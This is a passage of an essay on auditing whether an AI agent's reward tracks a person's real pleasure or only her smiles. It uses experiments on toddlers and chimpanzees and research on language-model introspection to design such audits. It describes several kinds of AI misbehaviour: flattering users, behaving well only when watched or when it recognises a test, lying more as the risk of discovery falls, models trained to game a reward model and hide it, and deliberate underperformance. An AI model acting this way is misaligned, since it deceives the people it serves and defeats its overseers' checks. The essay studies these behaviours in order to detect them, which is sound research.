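An agent that cares only about Zoe's pleasure, but is bad at reading her, could produce the same table. Suppose it repeats a layout with a probability equal to its confidence that she liked it. The table's four numbers would result if it were 90% confident when she is pleased and smiling, 70% when she is displeased but smiling, 30% when she hides her pleasure, and 10% when she looks and feels displeased. This agent has the motive the company wanted, and treating a smile as evidence of pleasure is reasonable, because people smile more often when they are pleased.

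To separate belief from motive, the auditors need to vary a third factor, whether the agent knows how Zoe feels. They could repeat the experiment after Zoe has told the agent which layouts she likes and warned it that it can't tell from her face how she feels.

| | Either agent, not told | Attached to pleasure, told | Attached mainly to smiles, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and pleased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
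| Smiling and displeased | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Not smiling and pleased | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Not smiling and displeased | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent may not believe what it is told. To check, the auditors could ask it to predict which layout Zoe will choose tomorrow for her own files, in a task scored only on accuracy. If it predicts that she will avoid a layout and then uses that layout for her anyway, ignorance of her preference is an unlikely explanation. If it predicts that she will choose the layout, the trial provides little evidence about its motive. Even a correct prediction leaves some doubt, since language models can state what a person believes and then fail to act on it.

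Byrnes similarly argues in *Social drives 1* that if Bob is suffering and Alice doesn't know, her failure to help him is almost no evidence about how much sympathy she has. He adds that anyone who cares about another person's wellbeing can be manipulated by a good actor. Even an agent whose reward is attached to the right concept is therefore likely to fail some trials in which nobody has told it the truth. However, *The emergence of human prosociality*, a review of research on empathy, says that knowing how someone feels is not enough to produce concern, which also requires some positive regard for that person.

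However, an agent may have a reason to avoid learning how Zoe feels. The auditors could let it ask her a follow-up question for a small penalty. An agent whose reward is attached to her pleasure would often have reason to ask, since the answer would help it please her next time, while one whose reward is attached to her smile would gain less. But an agent might also avoid asking because it cares how she feels and finds her displeasure unpleasant. Repeatedly declining to ask would be a warning sign under either explanation.

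Young children seem to consider why someone is upset. Emotion Researcher's *Social Emotions and their Prosocial Functions in Early Childhood* describes an experiment by Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello on whether three-year-olds show less concern for an adult whose distress is unjustified. Children who saw the adult overreact to a minor inconvenience intervened and checked on the adult less often. Children who did not know the cause responded much as children did to justified distress. It is sensible to respond to a cue when there is no evidence against it, but an auditor who tested only the uninformed children might have concluded that children respond to crying regardless of its cause.

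### Toddlers who see harm but no distress

Developmental psychologists have also tested whether children feel sympathy for a victim who shows no emotion. Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), in *Sympathy Through Affective Perspective Taking and Its Relation to Prosocial Behavior*, tested 64 children aged about 18 months or two years. An adult spent 45 seconds admiring her necklace or belt, drawing a picture or making a clay bird. In the harm condition, a second adult then took or destroyed it. In the neutral condition, the second adult did the same to a similar object, such as a blank sheet of paper. The first adult watched with a neutral face in both conditions. A coder who did not know the condition rated her expression in 64 of these episodes, judging it neutral in 62 and slightly positive in two.

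Thirteen of the 32 children in the harm condition looked at the victim with concern, compared with four of 32 in the neutral condition. Later the same adult let go of a helium balloon and was visibly sad. Twenty-one of the children who had seen her harmed helped, shared with or comforted her, compared with 12 of those in the neutral condition.

This is good evidence that toddlers do not need a sad face to show concern. It is weaker evidence that they respond to the victim's state, because the scene was staged and she had presumably suffered no real loss. They must have responded to situational cues, such as the tearing of a picture she had said she liked. Vaish and colleagues think the children probably took her perspective but allow that some may have relied on experience of similar events at home or in day care. The second adult's mild aggression, which occurred only in the harm condition,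 may also have been a cue. An audit that removes the smile likewise leaves other cues in place, and the reward may have become attached to one of them.

Some researchers doubt that toddlers' reactions to distress show empathy. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* found that toddlers looked as unhappy hearing white noise as watching someone cry, whereas adults showed more sadness at the crying. The paper argues that earlier studies of toddlers lacked a credible control condition. It tested reactions to a display of emotion, so it does not directly contradict the result with the neutral-faced victim. It does give auditors a reason to include an unpleasant stimulus unrelated to anyone's feelings, such as a car alarm, because an agent that turns down the volume on a crying person may only be reacting to the noise.

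### Helping without being seen

If toddlers help in order to get approval, they should help less when the person cannot see them. Hepach, Haberl and colleagues (2016), in *Toddlers Help Anonymously*, tested this with 144 children aged 18 months. An adult dropped a ball into a box and tried to reach it but couldn't, and the child could return it by lifting a handle. The adult made eye contact with some children, was visible but ignored others, and for the rest was a stranger behind a curtain. Another set of children saw the adult throw the ball in deliberately, as part of a game.

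| Share of children who returned the ball | Adult engages with child | Adult visible but passive | Adult behind a curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult needs help | 10 of 24 (42%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Adult is playing | 17 of 24 (71%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |

The game is a check on what the children believed. They played less as the adult became more remote, so they evidently noticed the curtain. Without that result, the steady rate of helping might have meant that they had not noticed it.

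The groups were small, though. The gap between 42% and 38% has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points, so a fairly large fall in helping could have gone undetected. The child's parent was also in the room, and the hidden adult said "Ah, there is the ball" whenever the ball came back, which signalled success but did not express thanks. In another experiment with 48 children, the recipient left the room before a string pulled from outside made an object fall to the floor. Hepach and colleagues report that the toddlers helped as often as when she was present.

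Toddlers sometimes behave differently when they are unobserved. In an experiment described in University of Washington Magazine's *Playtime proves toddlers pick up third-party emotions*, an adult got angry as another adult played with a toy. If the angry adult then left or turned her back, toddlers grabbed the toy within one second. If she stayed where they could see her face, now neutral, they waited five seconds on average. The children understood that she disapproved, but her disapproval affected them mainly when she might react. An auditor would want to know whether the agent follows the same pattern or responds to disapproval even when the person can't react.

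A person who wants credit for helping should be disappointed when somebody else helps instead. *A New Look at Children's Prosocial Motivation* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2013) reviews an experiment in which two-year-olds saw an adult drop something he needed. One group could help him. Parents held back the children in two other groups, who saw either a second adult help him or nobody help him. The researchers measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal. Pupil size fell, relative to the children who saw no help, both in those who helped and in those who watched someone else help. Each group had only 12 children, and a child might also relax because a task has been completed. In a similar experiment, chimpanzees' pupils shrank after they helped but stayed wider when a third party helped instead.

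The company could run this test on its agent by letting a colleague solve Zoe's problem. An agent with Sympathy Reward should welcome that, while one that cares only about being approved of would gain nothing and might get in the colleague's way. The auditors can log the reward directly, so they would not need to measure pupil size.

Researchers still dispute the evidence that toddlers help for another person's sake. Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, observe that infants' helping often looks like a game and suggest that infants may just enjoy interacting with people. The curtain experiment is some evidence against this, because the curtain reduced playing but, judging by the numbers, did not reduce helping.

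### Giving people what they need

If a misled person asks for something that won't help her, the agent cannot both satisfy the request and meet the need. Hepach, Benziad and Tomasello (2019), in *Chimpanzees help others with what they want*, gave this choice to 40 three-year-olds. An adult wanted a marble from a box and stretched out her hand for a short stick, though only a long one could reach the marble. The child could push either stick to her. In a control condition, she had a bucket instead of the box and did not need one stick more than the other.

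When the adult and child could both see which stick was longer, children overrode her request and gave her the long stick in 78% of trials when she needed it and 38% when she didn't. In another version, covers made the sticks look equally long to the adult, so only the child could see the difference. Children then gave her the long stick in 33% of trials when she needed it and 35% when she didn't, so their apparent concern for her needs disappeared when she was misled.

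Before the experiment, the researchers considered that covers might make children doubt their own view and become reluctant to correct an adult. If so, the children who failed to correct the adult lacked confidence, not motivation. In earlier work by Martin and Olson, which Hepach and colleagues cite, children corrected an adult 52% to 69% of the time when the adult could not see that a tool was broken, so the covers do not always have this effect. An agent that fails to correct Zoe's mistaken praise may also be unsure that she is mistaken, so the auditors should check how confident it is before they call it a flatterer.

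The researchers gave eight chimpanzees a similar choice, with straws and a box of juice. When a partner chimpanzee reached for the long straw, they pushed that straw across in 66% of trials if the juice was there and 47% if it wasn't. When the partner reached for the short straw, they pushed the long one across in 49% of trials with the juice and 53% without. The chimpanzees therefore passed the test when request and need agreed, but showed no sign of concern for the need when the two differed.

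Eight animals are too few to settle what chimpanzees care about, and other researchers contest the contrast with children. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* tested 36 chimpanzees and 36 infants, varying whether a person reached for an object and whether he offered a reward for it. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* argues that chimpanzees perform much like children in such settings and help without any reward. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists the same experiments as showing that chimpanzees helped but needed clearer signals from the person. Hepach and Tomasello (2025), in *Instrumental helping motivations of children and chimpanzees*, accept that helping often looks alike in the two species but maintain that the motives differ. The company faces the same problem when two agents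 behave alike but have different attachments.

Researchers have also tested language models by setting users' approval against their interests. The auditors could borrow the design of the 2025 study that gave models each side of a moral conflict separately. It keeps the facts fixed and changes who is asking, so inconsistent answers reveal flattery even if nobody knows who was in the right. The agent could assess a dispute between Zoe and Tom, once at her request and once at his. This would expose an agent that tells each of them what they want to hear, but it couldn't show whether the agent wants their approval or their pleasure.

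### How many trials are enough

If the agent passes every trial, the auditors can calculate how often it might still fail. Let p be its true failure rate in one kind of trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the auditors would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

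A failure rate of 1% may be far too high. An agent that had 10,000 such encounters a day could fail in 100 of them and still be within the bound. The company would have to judge how much harm a single failure could do before choosing how many trials to run.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the auditors write ten scenes and produce 30 versions of each by changing names and wording. If the agent treats all the versions of a scene alike, the auditors have only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26%.

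The bound applies only to trials and people like those in the sample. Three hundred trials with forced smiles give no bound on how often the agent would use a video filter, or on how it would treat people the sample leaves out. Suppose the agent deceives only the most susceptible 2% of people, as language models learned to do with simulated users. About six of 300 randomly chosen testers would be susceptible, and the auditors would probably discover the problem. If the company instead used 300 of its own sceptical engineers, they might all report that the agent was honest.

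### Agents with a reason to pass

An agent can behave well in all five situations because it expects good behaviour to be useful. It might drop the unreadable layout because Zoe controls its budget, and leave the video filter alone because somebody would notice. The undiscovered repair should remove these reasons, but only if the agent believes nobody will find out. People are hard to convince of this. Hepach and colleagues cite work showing that adults almost always act as though someone is watching, and that even a picture of eyes can make them more helpful.

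Somebody is usually watching an artificial agent. The auditors log everything it does, and an agent that knows how AI companies work will expect that. They could check whether it believes it is being watched with another prediction task, such as forecasting which events will appear in Zoe's records. They would still have trouble creating a situation that the agent knew was private but that they could observe.

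An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Some current language models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like an evaluation. If the agent behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, more trials of the same kind will only measure more precisely how it behaves under test. Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour in these trials, because an agent that wanted to pass would have avoided it.

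### When nobody could catch the agent

The company most needs to know what the agent would do if it became so capable that people could neither detect its lies nor stop it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's pessimist argues that approval can produce cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can catch and shame one another. The optimist appeals to pride, such as wanting to deserve a cartoon character's respect. The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, which the optimist dismisses as very uncommon.

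The pessimist's more serious argument is that pride may keep someone honest for a while, but in the long run it may need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. The optimist suggests finding out why people occasionally need these experiences, hoping that the need depends on some setting that engineers could change in an artificial agent. The pessimist doubts it and thinks the need has deep causes. They leave this unresolved, although their wider argument probably depends on it. If approval-based honesty has to be renewed by a real risk of exposure, an agent that has escaped that risk could gradually lose its honesty, however sincere it was at first.

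The optimist agrees that fear of exposure would not be enough. A ruthless agent that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a very good plan. Until then, it would look the same in tests as an agent that took pride in its honesty.

The auditors could give the agent opportunities to overstate its success in a report when it believes the chance of discovery is 50%, 10%, 1% or 0.1%. If it lied more as the chance fell, that would be strong evidence for the pessimist's view of this agent. If it stayed honest throughout, that would be weaker evidence for the optimist's view, because the pessimist holds that even a slight chance of exposure can keep someone honest. The experiment would also have to last long enough for any decline in honesty to appear, and nobody knows how long that would take.

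Byrnes's pessimist describes another failure that no single trial would reveal. An agent that wanted everyone to feel constant bliss, but also wanted to follow social norms, might gradually shift the norms until people accepted constant bliss. The people around at the time would approve of each step. The optimist answers that an agent with foresight would notice what it was doing and object to the pattern as a whole. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible in practice but not inevitable, and that avoiding it depends on balancing the agent's motives correctly.

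We can learn little about the effects of power from the experiments on children, since an 18-month-old has almost none over the adult it helps. The company could give its agent control of a simulated town and see how it treats the inhabitants, but this would be informative only if the agent believed the town was real. The company could also give the agent real power over people, but if the agent misused that power, the company might be unable to take it back.

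## Asking the agent what it finds rewarding

The company cannot safely test what the agent would do with real power, but it can ask the agent. Suppose Zoe asks the agent why it helps her, and it replies, "I care whether you are happy, not whether you smile." This reply is evidence that the agent cares about her happiness only to the extent that an agent attached to smiles would be less likely to give it. An agent attached to smiles would also have a strong reason to give this reply, because it tends to make people smile.

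The auditors might learn little from this reply. If, for example, an agent attached to pleasure gives it 98% of the time and an agent attached to smiles gives it 90% of the time, hearing it multiplies the odds in favour of pleasure by only 98/90, or about 1.09. An admission would be much stronger evidence. If the two agents admit to caring about smiles in the remaining 2% and 10% of cases, a single admission multiplies the odds in favour of smiles by five.

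### What would make the reply true

For the reply to be a true self-report, the agent has to observe its own reactions, correctly work out what causes them, and sincerely report its conclusion. But it could also say something true without doing any of this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) therefore requires a self-report to be accurate and also to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. For example, a language model may correctly call itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to. Similarly, if the company's agent has read its own design documents, it may repeat that its reward responds to people's pleasure, and it would repeat this even if the reward had attached to smiles.

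The agent may fail at the first step because social rewards depend on very brief events. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* warns that shifts of attention lasting a fraction of a second are hard to notice, either during or afterward. People think their view of a scene is much more continuous than it is. The cortex can also retrieve its own activity from about half a second earlier, which makes it hard to tell what one was thinking at a given instant. An agent built this way might know that it felt good when Zoe looked up, but not whether it was thinking about her smile or her pleasure at that moment. The programmers could let it read the log, but its answer might then add nothing for the auditors, who already have the log.

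Working out the cause is harder still. The fixed circuit and the assessors' weights lie outside the world model, so the agent can't look them up. It has to infer its motives from its reactions, much as a man might realise he is jealous by noticing how often he checks his wife's phone. If smiles and pleasure always occurred together in training, the agent's experience, like the training log, is consistent with either being the cause of the reward.

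The agent has one source of evidence that a reader of the log lacks, which is its own reaction to imagined scenes. On Byrnes's account, thought assessors respond to thoughts as well as to events, so the agent can imagine Zoe forcing a smile and notice whether the idea appeals to it. But it may leave out details that would change its reaction. If it imagines Zoe's strained eyes but not her warm voice, it may conclude that forced smiles don't appeal to it, and then enjoy one when she actually forces a smile.

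### An answer that seeks approval

Sincerity is a particular problem because the motive being tested influences the agent's answer. An agent attached to smiles, praise or a good impression gains from whichever answer pleases the person asking. An agent attached to momentary pleasure would also tell Zoe that it cares whether she is happy. This is roughly true, but the agent would say it even if it were false, as long as she liked hearing it. Only an agent attached to something like informed approval would have a reason to volunteer an unwelcome answer.

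The agent could be sincere and still give a wrong answer. Because Approval Reward also responds to private thoughts, the agent might enjoy thinking of itself as caring, look harder for evidence that it is, and report what it found.

Byrnes accepts that motivated reasoning is real but rejects the stronger claim that evolution designed people to be mistaken about their own motives so that they could deceive others more convincingly. He associates that claim with Robin Hanson and Robert Trivers. He compares the genome to the code that trains an image classifier from random weights. Nobody could edit that code so that the trained classifier misidentified only the tyres of one model of Toyota. He argues that the genome likewise couldn't make people confused about one particular motive. In his view, people start life ignorant of everything, including their own motives, and find it easier to work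 out why they flinch than why they laugh.

One commenter suspected that even disagreeable truth-seekers choose what to argue about by subconsciously calculating status. Byrnes replied that status is too abstract for the genome to specify as a goal, and that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. If Byrnes is right, it is harder to dismiss someone who says he is not trying to impress anybody.

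His argument rules out only an inborn blind spot for a particular motive. An agent could still learn one through rewards for flattering thoughts. Developers can also train a finished network to conceal what it does, as they did with the 56 models in the auditing experiment. The same argument implies that if the genome can't make an agent confused about one particular motive, it can't supply accurate knowledge of that motive either, and neither can the programmer of a brain-like agent.

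### How well people know their own motives

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the classic case for doubting self-reports, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of the processes behind most of their choices and mostly infer or invent their explanations afterwards. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect known as choice blindness, in which people can fail to notice that somebody has swapped the outcome of their choice. Those who then explain the swapped choice are explaining one they never made. This shows that people can give reasons without consulting what actually moved them, but it doesn't show that they would have been wrong about the choice they did make.

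In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that experiments in the 1970s and 1980s probably underestimated how much people know about the way they make choices. Those experiments assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes of each option, but only about 40% of participants in the 2025 studies did so. The rest used shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute.

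In each of three studies, Morris and colleagues recruited 300 Americans, who made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options differed on nine attributes, and afterwards the participants reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

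Participants might have been drawing conclusions from their own choices, as anyone else could. To check, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their choices that an onlooker cannot infer.

This is good evidence that self-reports can be informative, but under favourable conditions. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, varied the attributes independently, and named them. A tenant who had only seen large homes with good kitchens would find it much harder to say which feature he was paying for, and an agent that has only seen smiles accompany pleasure would have the same difficulty. Even then, individual accuracy in the study ranged from near perfect to worse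 than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would be accurate, so an agent's confidence in its own insight might not predict its accuracy either.

### Language models describing what they have learned

Researchers can give a language model a tendency and then ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues (2025) did this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), their models that had learned to take or avoid risks could report the tendency with significant accuracy, although the training examples never described it.

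Plunkett and colleagues then tried the same thing with numbers. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each customer had randomly assigned weights for five attributes, and the models saw 50 choices per customer but never the weights. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute, their answers correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. The original models' answers correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense does not explain the result.

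Further training on accurate reports for half the customers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is encouraging for a company that hopes to train its agent to report known attachments and have the skill carry over to unknown ones. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may have created a disposition to state the weights without any introspection. The reports also concerned choices made on behalf of customers such as Macbeth, for whom being liked was not at stake.

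### Noticing a planted thought

Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect changes inside themselves. He told them that a researcher might insert a thought and asked whether they noticed anything. In some trials, he inserted one by adding the pattern of activity for a word to the network. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the word about 20% of the time. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the inserted word.

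Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He made the model reply with an irrelevant word, "bread", and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply, the model described the word as intended. Its account evidently depended on its earlier internal state, so altering that state could easily make the account false.

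Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the insertion experiment on two very large open models using 821 words. The Qwen model reported an insertion in up to 53.9% of usable trials, depending on the layer, but named the word correctly in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". At one setting it also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, so some of its reports came from a bias toward answering yes. Lederman and Mahowald compare the pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who notice that something has happened and then make up what it was. An agent like this might notice that Zoe's reaction had rewarded it but name the wrong cause. If it had learned to talk from people, its default guess could be "your happiness", as Qwen's was "apple".

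Smaller models did much worse in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026). Across more than 78,000 measurements, none of eight open models could tell whether Ferrara had altered its computation. Their pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet in two of the models, a probe detected the alteration from internal activity with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it after an alteration. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar result in a mid-sized Qwen model: the model denied insertions that its internal probabilities reflected. Auditors should therefore record each answer's probability as well as the answer itself, and trust a probe over a denial.

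### Predicting one's own behaviour

The company mainly wants to know what its agent will do, and asking the agent gives poor results on this. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models showed behaviours such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks, across nine evaluations and many situations. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations would bring out the behaviour.

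| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

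The models answered as accurately when the question wasn't about them, so they were probably relying on a general theory of how AI systems behave. The self-reports of the larger models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were no more accurate than those of the small ones. The one consistent effect of asking about the model itself was that models put their own rate of harmful behaviours 0.15 lower than the rate for AI agents in general. An approval-seeking agent would have the same bias, but these models may have learned from their developers to describe themselves as harmless.

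Researchers still disagree about whether models have any private knowledge of themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on a different kind of prediction and found no such advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. A model may be better at explaining an answer it has just given than at forecasting what it would do in a situation it has only read about, and the company would be asking for forecasts.

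### Why a brain-like agent may differ

Language models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, so they can talk fluently about motives whether or not they have examined any. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), models that have only learned to predict text claim to notice an insertion about equally often whether or not there was one. The ability to tell the difference appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests raised one model's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. So what these models report about themselves depends heavily on a kind of training that a brain-like agent might never receive.

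The architectures also differ. In a language model, an inserted concept joins the same stream of activity that produces the model's words. In a brain-like agent, the attachment sits in an assessor's weights, and the agent speaks when its value function favours a plan to speak, so there is no direct route from those weights to its words. However, the agent would experience thousands of its own rewards and might learn to predict its reactions as it learns to predict anything else. This could make it better than a language model at knowing what it enjoys, but nobody has built such an agent to test this.

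### Asking for predictions before the test

The auditors can ask the agent questions with checkable answers instead of "What do you care about?" Before running a discordant case, they ask how likely it is to reuse a layout for each combination of Zoe's face and feelings. One copy of the agent should make the predictions and another should take the test, because an agent that remembers predicting it would drop a layout might drop it to seem consistent.

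They also need another system's predictions for comparison. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) holds that a model with privileged access to its own state should be able to report on it better than another model given the same external information. The auditors could give a second, equally capable system the record of the agent's ordinary behaviour and ask it for the same predictions. In this invented example, Zoe has already told the agent which layouts she likes, so a failure to read her face can't explain the results.

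| Zoe's reaction | Agent's prediction | Observer's prediction | Share of trials in which the agent reuses the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and pleased | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Smiling and displeased | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Not smiling and pleased | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Not smiling and displeased | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent's average error is 0.25 and the observer's is 0.10. The observer had no basis for separating smiles from pleasure, so it predicted an intermediate value for both. The agent expected Zoe's pleasure to matter far more than her smile, but her smile mattered more. The auditors should discount what this agent says about its kindness.

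Following Blandfort and Pawar, the auditors should also ask the agent what a typical agent of its kind would do. If it gives the same numbers as it gave for itself, they have learned only what it believes about such agents. Changing the wording of the questions can also reduce the bias. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour, the correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct questions, perhaps because the models did not have to state a rate that made them look bad. The auditors could also ask the agent how rewarding each case will be and check the answer against the Steering Subsystem's log. If it predicts its rewards badly despite predicting its actions well, it knows its habits without understanding the motives behind them.

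A high score for accurate predictions would not make the agent's other statements trustworthy. If the agent seeks approval and knows that the auditors check its predictions, it would be accurate wherever they can check, because accuracy wins their approval. It could still give too favorable an account of what it would do if nobody could stop it.

### Planting an attachment and asking about it

The auditors also need to know whether the agent would notice an attachment. They could edit one group of copies so that an assessor responds slightly to something arbitrary that an agent wouldn't guess from human conversation, such as yellow clothing. They would leave another group unedited and let both work among people for a few weeks. The edited copies need that time because they can learn about the new attachment only from their own reactions. If 60 of 100 edited copies say that they find yellow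 clothing rewarding, but so do 55 of 100 unedited ones, most of the copies that say so are agreeing with the question.

If the edited copies reliably report the attachment, the auditors can plant one that the agent would be embarrassed to admit, such as a liking for praise. Copies that report a liking for yellow clothing but deny a liking for praise are probably hiding it or have convinced themselves that they don't have it. But praise may also be harder to distinguish from the things that accompany it.

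Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment, in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. They applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to conceal this. Without the add-on, the model's answers disclosed 2 of the 52 behaviours tested. With it, they disclosed 16, including one that the model had developed without direct training, but they never disclosed the aim behind all of the behaviours, which was to score well with the reward model. The company would be asking about an underlying aim of this kind.

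The add-on also produced false confessions. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests claimed some behaviour of this kind in 33.0% of responses, but models without the behaviour made the same claim in 15.8%. Shenoy and colleagues also tested two behaviours that models never admitted under direct questioning. The models described these in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviours were introduced after the add-on was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when the model used to train the add-on already had them. An agent that reports a recently planted attachment may therefore still fail to report one that has been there since early in its training.

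## Keeping an audit valid while the agent goes on learning

Suppose the auditors finish in March. They have found the concept of Zoe's pleasure, shown that the reward depends on it, staged discordant cases and questioned the agent, and they are satisfied. The agent keeps learning. By September its world model includes six months of new experience, but the audit results still describe the agent as it was in March.

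Those results can go out of date in four ways:

- The world model may represent Zoe's pleasure with a different pattern of activity, even though the concept means what it meant before.
- The assessor may change, because new corrections from the Steering Subsystem shift its weights from pleasure towards smiles.
- The concept may change its meaning. If Zoe starts using software that writes warm replies for her, the agent's idea of "she is pleased" may come to cover the software's tone.
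- The agent may influence what it notices or learns, for example by avoiding unhappy people.

### How quickly a fixed reader goes out of date

The effect of a changing pattern is the easiest to calculate. In this invented example, one direction in the world model's activity encodes "she is pleased", and the auditors compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. From one week to the next the similarity is 0.98, a turn of about 11 degrees. If each week's change is independent of the earlier ones, the expected similarity to the March direction after n weeks is

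0.98ⁿ

Each week, the direction keeps 0.98 of the previous week's direction and gains a component that is, on average, unrelated to the March direction. The expected similarity to the March direction is about 0.59 after 26 weeks, an angle of 54 degrees, and 0.35 after a year. An auditor who compared each week only with the week before would see a similarity of 0.98 every time.

A frozen probe might still work quite well despite this, because it only has to rank cases. Suppose its readings for pleased and displeased people differed by four standard deviations in March. Its AUC, the chance that it scored a random pleased person above a random displeased one, was then 0.998. If the similarity falls to 0.59 and the spread of the readings stays the same, the gap shrinks to 2.4 standard deviations, but the AUC is still 0.95.

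A frozen assessor is more vulnerable because it determines the size of the reward. Zoe's pleasure would bring only 59% of the reward it brought in March. The assessor's weights would also respond to whatever the world model now encodes along the old direction, and nobody has audited that.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The similarity would reach zero in about eight weeks if the direction kept turning the same way, but it would stop falling if the changes stayed within a limited range.

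### Drift in brains and language models

In neuroscience, representational drift is a gradual change in how neurons respond to something familiar while behaviour stays the same. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) analyses data in which the set of neurons responding to a given stimulus changed from day to day. The relations between responses to different stimuli changed much less, and sessions far apart differed only slightly more than sessions close together. This is evidence that drift stays within a limited range, at least over the periods the experiments covered.

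The amount of drift seems to vary between brain areas and experiments. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) cites reports of drift in the visual cortex of mice and people, but also a study in which face-selective neurons responded consistently for months. So the company can't apply a drift rate from neuroscience to its agent.

The longest recordings in *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026) span 208 days and come from electrodes on the brain's surface. The raw activity changed markedly between sessions, while a higher-level representation that a decoding model extracted from it stayed more consistent, even after more than 200 days. The changing activity therefore contained stable information, but this does not establish that a fixed circuit in the brain could have read it.

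Auditors can learn little about drift from stable behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses simple networks in which many different internal representations produce exactly the same outputs. When such a network moved at random among these representations, a decoder fitted to the starting one quickly became less accurate. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) explains that individual neurons can change a great deal without altering what the whole population computes. A probe fitted in March may therefore be inaccurate by September, even if the agent is still as warm towards Zoe.

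Results from language models are more encouraging. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was trained on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, and the other was the developer's chat model. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set and between −0.015 and +0.053 on a separate set.

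The size of the turn did not predict the change in accuracy, so the auditors can't measure the angle instead of running a new test. The probes' accuracy transferred, but so did a fault. On the separate set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. A probe for Zoe's pleasure that partly responded to her smile in March could likewise keep its score until September and still be partly responding to her smile.

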